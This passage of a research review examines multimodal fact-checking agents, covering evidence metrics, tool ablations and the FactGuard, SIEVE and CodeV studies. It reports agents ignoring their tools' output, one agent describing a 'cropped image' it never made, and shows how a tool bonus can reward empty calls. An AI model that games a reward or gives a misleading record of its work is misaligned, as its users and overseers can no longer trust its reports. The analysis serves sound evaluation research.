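4. Its SESR of 50.49% means that 771 of the 1,527 answers were both correct and sufficiently grounded.
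5. That leaves 378 correct verdicts without sufficient grounds, or 33% of the 1,149.

Some of these 378 answers are probably guesses that turned out to be right, because the agent has to choose between two labels even if it finds nothing useful, and can't answer "not enough evidence". An answer would fail the test whether the agent admitted that its evidence was thin or made something up. SESR measures only sufficiency, so it doesn't show how often the reasoning was unsupported.

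*RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a correct verdict based on inadequate evidence. A post claimed that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. The researchers' own agent, AgentFact, correctly answered "false", but it cited a page of stock photos of death row inmates and a general article about China's anti-corruption campaign, neither of which identifies the picture. The human fact-checker had found the original caption, which describes a sentencing rally for convicted criminals in Wenzhou in 2004.

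Xu and colleagues also had three people rate the explanations that AgentFact and an older system, LEMMA, gave for 40 posts. Both systems used the same model (GPT-4o-mini) and the same search service. A score of 1 is best.

| Average human rating | LEMMA | AgentFact | Reference explanation from the human fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning free of unsupported steps | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Evidence real, relevant and correctly used | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
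| Verdict well justified | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.94 |

Both systems did better at using evidence correctly than at justifying the verdict. An agent can quote a real page accurately and still draw a conclusion that the page doesn't support. Both systems had access to search but differed greatly, so access to search doesn't guarantee good reasoning.

### How much of the gain comes from the measure?

A model without search has only the picture and its memory, so it was always likely to do badly on SESR. For example, to refute an image showing a false exhibition date, it would need the real schedule in memory. Giving it access to records is therefore almost certain to raise SESR somewhat.

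The instructions differ as well. The prompt without tools requires the main fact in the image, a verdict and a reason. The agent's final prompt requires a fact-checking report on its investigation and a list of the observations it used. A model without tools might leave out a decisive fact it could have supplied, because its prompt doesn't require evidence. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version without tools that had to write the same kind of report, so we don't know how much of the 3.67% for GPT-5.5 is due to the prompt.

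The gain is still useful because readers can check a dated page, unlike a model's memory. But it isn't evidence that the model reasons better, or that the pages it cites led it to the verdict. They may not have, since *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that search agents often seem to look for confirmation of answers they already have.

Removing tools one group at a time gives a fairer comparison, because every version still has some outside evidence and writes the same kind of report. Wang and colleagues did this with a Qwen3.5-9B agent they had trained for the task.

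| Version of the trained agent | Balanced accuracy (%) | SESR (%) | Correct and sufficiently grounded, of 1,527 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 79.05 | 52.26 | 798 |
| Without web search | 74.37 | 35.89 | 548 |
| Without image retrieval | 74.52 | 40.01 | 611 |
| Without page reading and image comparison | 76.55 | 46.04 | 703 |

In each case, SESR fell by at least twice as many points as balanced accuracy. Removing web search lowered SESR by 16.37 points and balanced accuracy by 4.68, even though the agent could still search for images and open the pages where they appeared. The prompt stayed the same, so it can't explain these drops. The losses may be somewhat exaggerated, since the agent had learned to investigate with all its tools and had no chance to adapt. The comparison also lacks a version with the visual tools but no outside evidence.

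Human raters see a similar difference in the explanations. Braun and colleagues collected 185 ratings of fact-checks on 36 claims, comparing DEFAME with GPT-4o reasoning step by step without search. They reformatted GPT-4o's answers to look like DEFAME's. Raters found the two about equally coherent but thought DEFAME's evidence justified its verdicts much better. The study is small, with only 31 ratings of GPT-4o's answers.

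One pair of reports from that study concerns a photograph of a riot police officer with his boot on a protester's shoulder, supposedly at the 2010 G20 summit in Toronto. Both reports correctly answered "supported". DEFAME cited pages that used the photograph in coverage of the Toronto protests. Without search, GPT-4o argued that the picture reflected the "confrontational atmosphere" of the protests, which would be true of photographs from many other protests.

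### Training, and a judge that helped with it

Training the Qwen3.5-9B agent without changing its tools also made its reasoning better supported, raising its SESR from 42.89% to 52.26%. In the first stage, the agent learned from 4,872 successful investigations by the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. In the second, Gemini 3.7 Flash looked for the point where an investigation first went wrong and wrote a short hint. If the hint led the agent to a correct and well-supported answer, the agent then learned to make the same decision without the hint.

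Training also made the agent less likely to answer "refuted." Its recall on supported images rose from 51.19% to 80.11%, while its recall on refuted images fell from 93.48% to 78.00%. Because most test images are refuted, its correct verdicts fell from 1,268 to 1,199, but the share with sufficient grounds rose from 52% to 67%. The untrained agent probably answered "refuted" whenever it couldn't find support, which was often correct but not well justified.

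The trained agent has the highest SESR in the study, but Gemini 3.7 Flash helped to train it and then graded it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that model judges favor models trained on data from the judge or a related model, and that the bias is stronger for smaller models. The risk is probably lower here, because Gemini wrote only the hints and Qwen wrote the text that the agent learned from. But Gemini also selected which of the hinted investigations were good enough to use, so the agent may have learned to produce investigations that this particular judge rates highly.

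The agent leads GPT-5.5 by only 27 images (798 to 771). The second stage of training, which involved Gemini, also added 27. A small bias could account for either difference, so it isn't clear that the small agent gives better grounds than GPT-5.5.

Judge error is less likely to explain the much larger difference between models with and without tools. If the judge had wrongly passed half of GPT-5.5's 771 passing answers, the model's SESR would still be about 25%, compared with 3.67% without tools. The exact figures are less certain, because Wang and colleagues report no comparison between their judge and human graders and don't print the judge's prompt. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* reports such a comparison for a different judge, whose evidence scores correlated only weakly with people's.

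### Good evidence and a wrong verdict

SESR counts good evidence only when the verdict is right, so it doesn't measure how often a model finds what it needs and then misuses it. Pavlíček and colleagues measured this directly for text claims. They gave their Qwen model small collections of evidence in which the right passages were easy to find. A single search returned all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but accuracy on the three sets of claims was 81.0%, 74.2% and 65.0%.

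The system answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the evidence should have settled, and for 33 of them the model had all the reference evidence. In 15 of those cases, the model itself gave that answer. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but an automatic check overruled it. One of the claims said that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model found a sentence saying the holiday does honor them and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, the check changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

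The same problem occurs with images. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B the correct subject, the detail to check and the relevant evidence, the share of pairs it judged correctly rose from 18.46% to 74.89%. It still misjudged about a quarter of the pairs, despite having everything it needed. In another case, DEFAME checked a caption that said a photograph showed members of an Air Force spouses' club at a luncheon on April 24. It found an article about a real photograph of that event and wrongly answered "supported", without checking whether it was the same photograph. A reader who saw only DEFAME's report would probably have found it convincing.

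Finding the evidence may still be the bigger obstacle. On the 1,268 test posts in RW-Post, GPT-4o-mini got 34.5% of verdicts right from the post and its image alone, and 83.8% when Xu and colleagues supplied the evidence from the human fact-checks. AgentFact, which uses the same model but finds its own evidence on the web, got 57.8%.

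## What does a model gain by inspecting selected video frames?

Inspecting selected frames lets a model check a video using only a small part of it, but there is little evidence yet that this makes verdicts more accurate. Li and colleagues' agent, FactGuard, can search the web and examine one stretch of a video more closely. Its tools added only about two points before training, and no one has published a test of the trained version without them. *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice* (2026), by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, presents SIEVE, which reads a few selected pieces of a video and does about as well as a version that reads nearly everything.

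### Why frames have to be chosen

A 40-second clip at 30 frames per second contains 1,200 frames. Even at 100 tokens per frame (tokens are the units a model uses to process text and images), the clip would take up 120,000 tokens. During training, FactGuard's entire input was limited to 16,384 tokens. Most systems therefore use a small number of frames spaced evenly across the video.

How much sampling evenly spaced frames misses depends on how fast the picture changes. *CEVA* (2026) reports that videos in FakeSV, a dataset of Chinese short videos, average 39.88 seconds and 7.70 shots, or about one shot every five seconds. Eight evenly spaced frames from a video of that length are also about five seconds apart, which gives roughly one frame per shot on average. But some shots are much shorter than others, and a caption that stays on screen for only two seconds will probably fall between the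 sampled frames.

A model that can request frames can choose up to three things: which stretch of the video to look at, how many frames per second to take from it, and at what resolution. *AgentVidBench* (2026) fixes these controls one at a time in two agents built around Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy generally fell, with resolution and the choice of stretch mattering most in one agent and all three controls mattering about equally in the other. The agents were answering questions about videos, which is easier than fact-checking in one respect, because the question specifies what to look for, while a fact-checker first has to work out which detail would settle the matter.

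### The datasets: FakeSV, FakeTT and FakeVV

Most of the results below come from three collections of videos.

| | FakeSV | FakeTT | FakeVV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Douyin and Kuaishou (Chinese) | TikTok (English) | Four English-language news outlets |
| Fake / real | 1,810 / 1,814 | 1,172 / 819 | 51,000 / 51,000 |
| Period | October 2017 to February 2022 | May 2019 to March 2024 | November 2006 to February 2025 |
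| Length | 39.88 seconds on average | 47.69 seconds on average | Up to five minutes |
| What makes a video fake | False or misleading posts from the platform | False or misleading posts from the platform | A genuine news video with one detail of its title changed |

*FACT-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced FakeVV, a dataset built from videos by the BBC, the Guardian, CNN and the New York Times. For each video, the researchers looked for similar stories, and GPT-4o then replaced a person, place, event or organization in the title with one from those stories. In an invented example, "Minister arrives in Berlin for talks" might become "Minister arrives in Madrid for talks". Because the replaced detail is known, researchers can check whether a model found it as well as whether the model chose the right label. But every fake is made the same way, so a model that does well on FakeVV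 may only have learned to compare a title with its footage.

FakeSV and FakeTT contain deceptions that people really posted, but datasets like these can leak the correct label. Zhang and colleagues warn that some fake videos in older datasets carry a fact-checker's watermark or logo, so a model can label them correctly just by recognizing that mark.

Near-duplicates are another risk, because many people post the same footage of an event. *CEVA* keeps all videos of an event together in either the training set or the test set, so that a model can't succeed by memorizing the footage. FactGuard and SIEVE instead split the videos by date and test on the most recent 15%. That is closer to real use, but a story that was spreading around the cutoff date can appear in both sets.

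### Fact-R1 reasons without tools

FactGuard's predecessor, Fact-R1, can't request anything. It gets eight frames, the title and a transcript of the speech, and has to reason from those. Zhang and colleagues trained it from Qwen2.5-VL in three stages:

1. It learned from about 85,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. That model can't see video, so it worked from written descriptions and transcripts.
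2. It learned from 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers, with the better one reflecting human preferences.
3. It practiced on new examples and received a score for each answer. Most of the score depended on the verdict. Smaller parts rewarded the right format, naming the altered detail in a fake, and using words such as "First" and "However".

The reward for such words is odd, since a model can use them without reasoning more carefully. Even so, training raised accuracy by about 20 to 28 points without any tools. Fact-R1 got 75.6% of verdicts right on FakeSV, 74.4% on FakeTT and 81.2% on FakeVV, compared with 55.6%, 54.9% and 52.9% for an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

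It's less clear how much of this depends on the pictures. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy on FakeVV fell from 81.2% to 66.8% without the audio, which would make speech very important. But they give the same four figures for removing the first training stage, so at least one result is probably a copying error.

### FactGuard's two passes

FactGuard also starts from Qwen2.5-VL, in the 7-billion-parameter version. In its first pass, it reads the video, transcript and title, and considers whether it has enough to judge them. If so, it asks for no tools. Otherwise it can call one or both of these:

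- FactProbe searches the web. It filters the results by type of source and returns titles, links and short snippets. It doesn't open the pages, although the prompt tells the model that it does.
- ClipScout inspects part of the video. The model names a time span, such as 00:05 to 00:10, and a program takes four evenly spaced frames from it. The program arranges them in a 2×2 grid and shrinks the grid if it exceeds a size limit. The model can use ClipScout at most once per video.

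In the second pass, the model reads the original material again along with the results from the tools, and answers "real" or "fake".

The model gets no third pass, so it can't follow up on what it finds. It may send several search queries, but it has to write them all before it sees any results. If the closer look reveals a legible street sign, the model can't then search for the street. DEFAME and EviScene, the image-checking agents described earlier, can use one result to decide on the next step.

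ClipScout gives the model more closely spaced frames. Four frames from a five-second span are a little over a second apart, about four times as dense as eight frames over 40 seconds. But each frame gets only a quarter of the grid's pixels, which may make small print harder to read. The model also has to choose the span based on the original frames and the transcript, so it can easily miss a brief event that neither shows any sign of.

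One of Li and colleagues' examples is a video titled "Toronto Bar Cheer at Kevin Durant's Injury", about a basketball player who was hurt during the NBA Finals. FactGuard ran a search to check whether Toronto Raptors fans had cheered, and requested frames from seconds 10 to 20. The search results confirmed that they had. The model described the frames as showing Durant on the ground and a crowd that seemed to be cheering, and it answered "real".

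Li and colleagues present this as a success, but the frames seem to have added little. Four still pictures are weak evidence of cheering, and the transcript already included the commentators' complaints about the cheering. The title also mentions a bar, while the query asked about fans in general. Neither tool established that the people in the video were in a bar.

### How FactGuard learns to call a tool

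In the first of two training stages, FactGuard learned to imitate examples of complete checks, including the tool calls, written by the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The larger model was given the correct verdict for each example. Li and colleagues discarded examples with a wrong verdict or a broken format, and inspected some of the rest by hand. But a model given the verdict can still write reasoning that reaches it without depending on the evidence.

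The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task repeatedly and a program scores each attempt. The score for an attempt $\tau$ has four parts:

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{acc}}(\tau) + R_{\text{format}}(\tau) + \lambda R_{\text{risk}}(\tau) + R_{\text{tool}}(\tau).$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a right verdict, and $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards an answer laid out as the prompt requires. $R_{\text{risk}}$ subtracts $\alpha$ for calling a real video fake and $\gamma$ for calling a fake video real, and $\lambda$ sets how much these penalties count. $R_{\text{tool}}$ depends on both the tool call and the verdict:

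$$R_{\text{tool}}(\tau) = \begin{cases} r^{+}, & \text{if the model used a tool and was right,}\\ -r^{-}, & \text{if it used a tool and was wrong,}\\ 0, & \text{if it used no tool.}\end{cases}$$

The learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same video. FactGuard makes eight attempts, and each gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R(\tau_i) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

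which measures how far its score is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A further term keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

Suppose, with invented values, that a right verdict earns 1 point, the correct format earns 1, the risk term subtracts 1 for any wrong verdict, and the tool bonus and penalty are both 0.5.

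| Attempt | Accuracy + format + risk + tool | Score | Number of attempts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a tool | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Right, no tool | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.53 |
| Wrong, with a tool | 0 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1.40 |
| Wrong, no tool | 0 + 1 − 1 + 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.01 |

The average score is 1.31 and the standard deviation is 1.30. For the first row, (2.5 − 1.31) / 1.30 is about 0.92. The model learns most strongly to avoid wrong answers reached with a tool, and it learns to prefer right answers reached with a tool over those reached without one.

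That preference is a problem if the tool made no difference. Li and colleagues say that their reward penalizes unnecessary tool use, but the formula only checks whether the verdict is right. Suppose the model would be right with probability $p$ whether or not it calls a tool. With the values above, a useless call changes its expected score by

$$0.5p - 0.5(1-p) = p - 0.5,$$

which is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time. The model can therefore learn to call tools routinely on easy videos. The effect on accuracy seems to be small either way: without the tool reward, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.7% on FakeSV and from 75.3% to 74.7% on FakeTT.

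The risk term lets a developer choose which mistakes to avoid. Li and colleagues trained FactGuard with three ratios of $\alpha$ to $\gamma$.

| Cost of a false alarm : cost of a missed fake | 2:1 | 1:1 | 1:2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on FakeSV | 83.2% | 82.2% | 80.8% |
| Recall on FakeSV | 75.0% | 80.6% | 82.1% |
| Precision on FakeVV | 86.6% | 85.8% | 83.2% |
| Recall on FakeVV | 79.3% | 82.1% | 83.7% |

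On FakeSV, doubling the penalty for false alarms raised precision by one point, as expected, but lowered recall by 5.6 points.

### How much of FactGuard's accuracy comes from its tools?

The complete system got 79.3% of verdicts right on FakeSV and 75.3% on FakeTT. Giving the same tools to the untrained model raised its accuracy by only about two points on each dataset.

| Accuracy (%) | FakeSV | FakeTT |
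|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained, no tools | 55.6 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained, with tools | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| FactGuard without reinforcement learning | 62.0 | 67.9 |
| FactGuard without imitation of examples | 73.1 | 71.6 |
| FactGuard without the risk term | 78.5 | 74.9 |
| FactGuard, complete | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| Fact-R1 (trained, no tools) | 75.6 | 74.4 |

Li and colleagues don't report results for the trained FactGuard with its tools switched off, which would be the most useful comparison. They also don't test FactProbe and ClipScout separately, before or after training. We therefore can't tell whether looking more closely at the video helps, or by how much.

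One row comes close to a test without tools. Li and colleagues say that when they skipped the imitation stage, the model collapsed toward reasoning without tools during reinforcement learning. That version still reached 73.1% on FakeSV, a gain of 17.5 points over the untrained model without tools, compared with 23.7 points for the complete system. On FakeTT it gained 16.7 points, compared with 20.4. The remaining points could come from the tools or from the imitation examples, which this version never saw. Most of the improvement probably comes from training on the datasets.

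FactGuard also scores higher than Fact-R1, by 3.7 points on FakeSV, 1.8 on FakeVV and 0.9 on FakeTT. The FakeTT test set has about 300 videos, so a 0.9-point lead is about three videos. The two systems were also trained on different examples with different rewards, so even the gap on FakeSV doesn't isolate the effect of tools.

Outside evidence can help on the FakeSV and FakeTT datasets. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) describes a system that uses a separate language model to read what it retrieves. Removing that model lowered macro F1 by 5.7 points on FakeSV and 10.1 on FakeTT, the largest drop from removing any of the system's three language-model components. This result supports using search, but it isn't evidence for or against inspecting frames.

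Tools may also help a model trained to use them more than the small gain without training suggests. *TUE-Detector* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model programs that measure features such as lighting, motion and the shapes of letters, and had it identify videos made entirely with AI. The fully trained system was right 96.90% of the time, but only 82.99% of the time without the stage in which it learned from examples of tool use. Like FactGuard, it seems to need such examples before it practices using the tools.

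### SIEVE reads only what is inside the video

SIEVE has no web search. It examines how much of a video a system needs to read, and it uses one model to read and another to judge.

Before either model starts, ordinary programs find the cuts and divide the whole video into at most ten slots. For each slot they prepare up to four kinds of evidence: the on-screen text, the speech, three frames that give a general view, and one or two "key" frames. One key frame is the picture least like the general view. The other shows the most prominent on-screen text as sharply as possible.

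The agent, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, starts with the video's description and one thumbnail per slot. It then opens one piece of evidence at a time until it ends the search or has opened 24 pieces. A 2-billion-parameter verifier model receives the description and the opened pieces and outputs "fake" or "real".

This arrangement produces an unusually clear record, since a reader can see everything the verifier saw and the agent can't add claims of its own, because its notes don't go to the verifier. But the verifier answers in one word, so the record doesn't show which pieces of evidence led to the verdict.

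Zhao and colleagues compared several choices of evidence.

| What the verifier read along with the description | FakeSV accuracy | FakeTT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the trained agent selected | 92.62% | 91.64% |
| All text and speech, and up to 24 evenly spaced frames | 92.25% | 89.63% |
| Evidence that an untrained agent selected | 88.56% | 84.95% |
| Nothing | 77.12% | 66.22% |
| The same amount of evidence as the trained agent selected, chosen at random | 61.99% | 55.85% |

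When the verifier read only the selected evidence, it classified two more of the 542 test videos correctly on FakeSV, and six more of the 299 on FakeTT, than when it read everything. Differences this small could easily be chance. Zhao and colleagues may be right that too much material hides the decisive clues, but the results better support the conclusion that the verifier loses little or nothing by reading only the selected evidence.

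The two lowest rows are harder to interpret, because real evidence from the same video did worse than no evidence. This is probably because every version in the table except "all text and speech" uses the same verifier, which was trained on selected evidence. Another model, Kimi K2.5, had also removed training examples in which the evidence didn't fit the right verdict. The verifier therefore had little training with irrelevant evidence or with none, and one trained for those conditions would probably do better. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues cite scores of 78.41% on FakeSV and 70.90% on FakeTT for BERT, a small text-only model. About two thirds of the FakeTT test videos are fake, so answering "fake" every time would also beat the two lowest rows on that dataset.

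The random evidence helps rule out one shortcut. GPT-5.5 wrote the agent's training examples with access to each video's label. Its instructions were to stop exploring a fake video once it found something that disproved the claim, but to keep exploring a real one. A verifier might therefore learn that a small collection of evidence means the video is fake. But the random collections were the same size as the selected ones and gave much worse results, so size alone can't explain SIEVE's accuracy.

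SIEVE's 92.62% on FakeSV isn't directly comparable with FactGuard's 79.3%, because the two papers' scores for the same older models differ by more than ten points.

### Most of the useful evidence is text and speech

The agent opened 7.76 pieces of evidence per video on FakeSV and 7.89 on FakeTT, and fewer than three of them were pictures.

| Average per video | FakeSV | FakeTT |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen text | 3.3 | 2.7 |
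| Speech | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Frames | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Each visual piece contains at most three frames, so the agent saw about eight frames at most, roughly as many as Fact-R1 gets by default. A text-recognition program covers on-screen text much more densely, reading two frames every second. Eight evenly spaced frames would probably miss a two-second caption, and the program is a more dependable way to catch it than having a model guess which frames to inspect.

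SIEVE's training also encourages this balance. When the agent's verdict is correct, it gets a bonus for the breadth of its evidence, with new text counting for 45% and visual evidence for 25%. The visual part reaches its maximum after two pieces, and each visual piece carries a slightly larger penalty than a piece of text. The agent's average of 2.6 to 2.7 visual pieces is close to the number this reward encourages, so it isn't a pure measure of how much pictures matter.

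SIEVE usually needs only a few pieces of evidence. With a limit of two pieces, macro F1 was 82.90% on FakeSV and 72.60% on FakeTT. With a limit of 12, it was 90.55% and 90.10%, and doubling the limit to 24 added only 1.86 and 0.62 points. Selecting evidence gives the verifier less to read, but it may not reduce the total computation, because the programs still have to process the whole video first and the agent that selects the evidence is four times the size of the verifier.

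One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows why text can be so effective. A video appears to show a woman breastfeeding a cat on a plane, but two on-screen captions are enough to refute the claim. One describes the scene, and the other reads "It was all a staging shot in a studio".

In this case, though, someone had already fact-checked the video and written the result on it, so SIEVE only had to find that text. GPT-5.5's instructions for fake videos listed "explicit debunk text" as something to look for. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many test videos contain such text. Where it exists, it is the same kind of leakage as a fact-checker's watermark, and a newly posted false video is unlikely to have it.

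SIEVE also can't check a claim that nothing in the video contradicts. If the Harrowford flood clip from the earlier example were silent and had no date on screen, opening every piece of evidence wouldn't show that it was from 2019. If a system can reach 92% on FakeSV without any outside source, then most of the fakes in FakeSV are recognizable from the post itself.

Zhao and colleagues trained SIEVE on FakeTT and then tested it on FakeVV without further training, which gives some idea of how well the method transfers. It got 73.2% of verdicts right, compared with 67.8% for GPT-5.5 and 67.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Evidence from inside the video should be useful on FakeVV, because the footage is genuine and may identify the person or place that someone changed in the title. SIEVE caught 80% of the fakes, but its precision of 70.4% implies that it also flagged about a third of the genuine video-title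 pairs.

### Choosing where to look and recognizing what is there

A closer look can fail because the model picks the wrong part of the video or because it misses what the right part shows. FactGuard's results don't separate these failures, but *WeVisForensics* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) does, for the different task of recognizing AI-generated video.

The system starts with an overview of up to 16 frames. A 4-billion-parameter model, the investigator, then chooses a moment or time window and one of six inspectors. Four inspectors check the picture for problems with appearance, physics, common sense or on-screen text, and the other two check the sound. For most visual checks, the inspector gets two frames per second from the chosen window. The investigator reads the inspector's report before deciding what to do next. It can call inspectors up to four times per video, and did so 2.19 times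 on average.

Du and colleagues first trained all the models on examples. They then trained the investigator and the visual inspectors further through practice and tested every combination of the earlier and later versions.

| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Earlier inspectors | Later inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier investigator | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Later investigator | 93.2% | 95.2% |

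Improving only the investigator added 1.9 points, improving only the inspectors added 0.7, and improving both added 3.9. The inspectors' reports improved a great deal even on identical frames. On videos from generators absent from training, the physics inspector's F1 rose from 72.7% to 91.9% on matched calls. The earlier inspector had often looked at the right part of the video without recognizing the problem.

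In one AI-generated video, handwritten text warps during the clip. The earlier inspectors found nothing wrong with the letters, whichever investigator called them. The later inspectors reported the malformed letters, but the earlier investigator attributed them to a hand-drawn style and still answered "real". Only the later investigator, which directed the text inspector to the seventh second, used the report to reach the right verdict.

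## Do models use what their tools return?

Models often don't use what their tools return, at least when the tool enlarges part of a photograph the model already has. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tampered with the crops that two existing agents requested, and the agents changed only 1% to 6% of their final answers.

Most of the evidence comes from general questions about photographs, such as the color of a small object, not from misinformation. Unlike a search result, a crop also shows nothing that wasn't in the original picture. These studies therefore show that a record of tool calls can make an answer look better grounded than it is, but not how often fact-checking agents ignore the pages they open.

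### How a call can make no difference

A cropping tool cuts out the rectangle that the model specifies and returns it enlarged. The full image stays in the model's context, so the model can still answer from it, from the options listed in the question, from memory or by guessing. If the model crops the wrong area but answers correctly in one of these ways, the record still shows an inspection followed by a correct answer.

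The same thing could happen in a fact-check. Suppose the agent checking the Harrowford flood photograph answers "refuted" to nearly every dramatic picture. It opens the newspaper article from March 2019, cites it and answers "refuted". The article is sufficient evidence, and a reader can check it. But the agent would also have answered "refuted" if the article had been dated that morning, and it would have been wrong.

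### Does the crop show the right object?

Hou and colleagues first used GPT-4o to check whether each crop was relevant to its question in V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs. They counted the tool use as faithful if at least one crop showed something the question asked about. Tool use was faithful in 57% of the correct answers from an agent called DeepEyes and 43% of those from another called Pixel-Reasoner.

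They also tested Thyme, which writes code to edit images, and their own agent, CodeV. HR-Bench has even larger photographs than V\* and comes in 4K and 8K versions. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy and the second is the share of all questions that the agent answered correctly with a relevant crop.

| Right / right with a relevant crop (%) | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
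| DeepEyes | 84.8 / 49.7 | 73.1 / 24.7 | 69.1 / 6.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6 / 34.1 | 70.1 / 20.1 | 68.5 / 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 / 7.0 | 76.8 / 1.0 | 71.2 / 1.2 |
| CodeV | 84.8 / 68.0 | 76.1 / 33.5 | 71.3 / 13.3 |

On the largest images, about nine in ten of DeepEyes' correct answers came without a relevant crop. That figure could be somewhat too high, because GPT-4o, which judged the crops, answers only 61.3% of the HR-Bench 8K questions correctly and may miss small objects in crops too.

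Thyme scored low for a different reason. It called a tool in fewer than 10% of its runs and often reasoned about a "cropped image" it had never made.

The test passes a crop that shows only one of two objects, even if the question is about how they relate. It also can't establish that the model used a relevant crop.

### What happens when the crop is wrong or blank?

To test that, Hou and colleagues ran the agents on V\* and altered every image the tool returned. They blanked out the image, replaced it with noise, swapped in a different part of the photograph, or removed it. These are the results for blank crops.

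| Share of questions where this changed (%) | Reasoning | Later tool calls | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 39.7 | 18.3 | 2.1 |
| DeepEyes | 5.8 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| CodeV | 85.9 | 48.9 | 9.6 |

DeepEyes nearly always continued with the same reasoning after receiving a blank image, which is strong evidence that it wasn't reading the crop. CodeV usually reacted, and in about half the cases it changed its later tool calls, for example by trying another crop. It still kept more than 90% of its answers. Hou and colleagues found that it often switched to another method, such as reasoning in text alone. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the tool's output, but it does suggest that the model could answer without it.

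Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, ran a similar experiment on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They replaced each crop with one from a mostly different area and left the written reasoning unchanged. Average accuracy on V\* and the two versions of HR-Bench changed by at most 1.64 points, and no change was statistically significant. When they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the written reasoning, accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points.

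The contrast between words and pictures is probably exaggerated, because a mistake in the text can give the model a wrong conclusion to copy, while a wrong crop only removes information. In multi-step runs, some of the text that Liu and colleagues kept may also describe what the original crop showed.

### How much of the improvement comes from the tool?

When an agent's accuracy rises after it is trained to use a tool, the model may have become better at answering the questions on its own, though researchers often credit the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated the two effects by testing the same model with and without the tool throughout training.

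They trained two models with a cropping tool, rewarding only correct answers. Qwen3-VL had learned to use such a tool before, while Qwen2.5-VL had not. They tested each model at 21 points on six benchmarks. If $G(t)$ is accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it at time $t$, then

$$\text{change with the tool} = \text{change without the tool} + [G(t) - G(0)].$$

The last term is the part of the change that depends on having the tool. Ma and colleagues added up the size of each part over all of training, and the tool's part made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. The calculation ignores whether a change was up or down, so these percentages aren't shares of the improvement. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's advantage shrank as the model's performance without the tool improved.

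After training with the tool, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy when tested without it rose from 48.4% to 63.6%, and Qwen3-VL's rose from 53.0% to 68.1%. The same models given the same training without the tool reached 64.4% and 67.8%. Practice with the tool therefore added almost nothing to accuracy without it, and any training on those questions would have produced most of the 15-point gains.

Ma and colleagues then split $G$ into gains and harms. A gain is a question that the model gets wrong without the tool and right with it, and a harm is the reverse. Either can occur even when the model doesn't call the tool, because the tool's description in the prompt can affect the answer. During training, harms fell steadily in both models. Gains from calling the tool rose early and then leveled off in Qwen2.5-VL, and declined in Qwen3-VL. The models mainly learned to avoid being misled by the tool.

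The failures that remained were mostly not cases of ignored evidence. On three of the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL had 370 questions that it got wrong without the tool both before and after training, and still got wrong with it. It had made no call on 271 of them, and in a sample of 100 of these, two of the authors judged that it should have called the tool in 82. It had cropped the image for the other 99:

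- 52 crops showed the wrong area.
- 37 showed enough to answer the question, but the model still got it wrong.
- 10 showed the right area, but the object was still too small or unclear.

When a tool call turned a wrong answer into a right one, the crop was usually the reason. Human reviewers and Gemini 3 Pro both accepted the crop as a sensible explanation in 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187 such cases, but in only 52 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82. Models with more exposure to a tool may use its output better, though Qwen3-VL is also the stronger model overall.

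### Why a reward can encourage empty calls

The earlier calculation for FactGuard, the video-checking agent, used an equal bonus and penalty, but the same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose that training adds $r^{+}$ for a right answer reached with a tool and subtracts $r^{-}$ for a wrong one. With an empty call, one that has no effect on the answer, the model is right with probability $p$ either way, so the call changes its expected score by

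$$p\,r^{+} - (1-p)\,r^{-} = p\,(r^{+}+r^{-}) - r^{-}.$$

This is positive whenever

$$p > \frac{r^{-}}{r^{+}+r^{-}}.$$

With no penalty, an empty call pays whenever the model has any chance of being right.

The tool term in FactGuard's reward has this form. FactGuard's verdicts on FakeSV are right 79% of the time on average. For a video with that chance of a right verdict, the penalty would have to be almost four times the bonus for an empty call to lower the expected reward.

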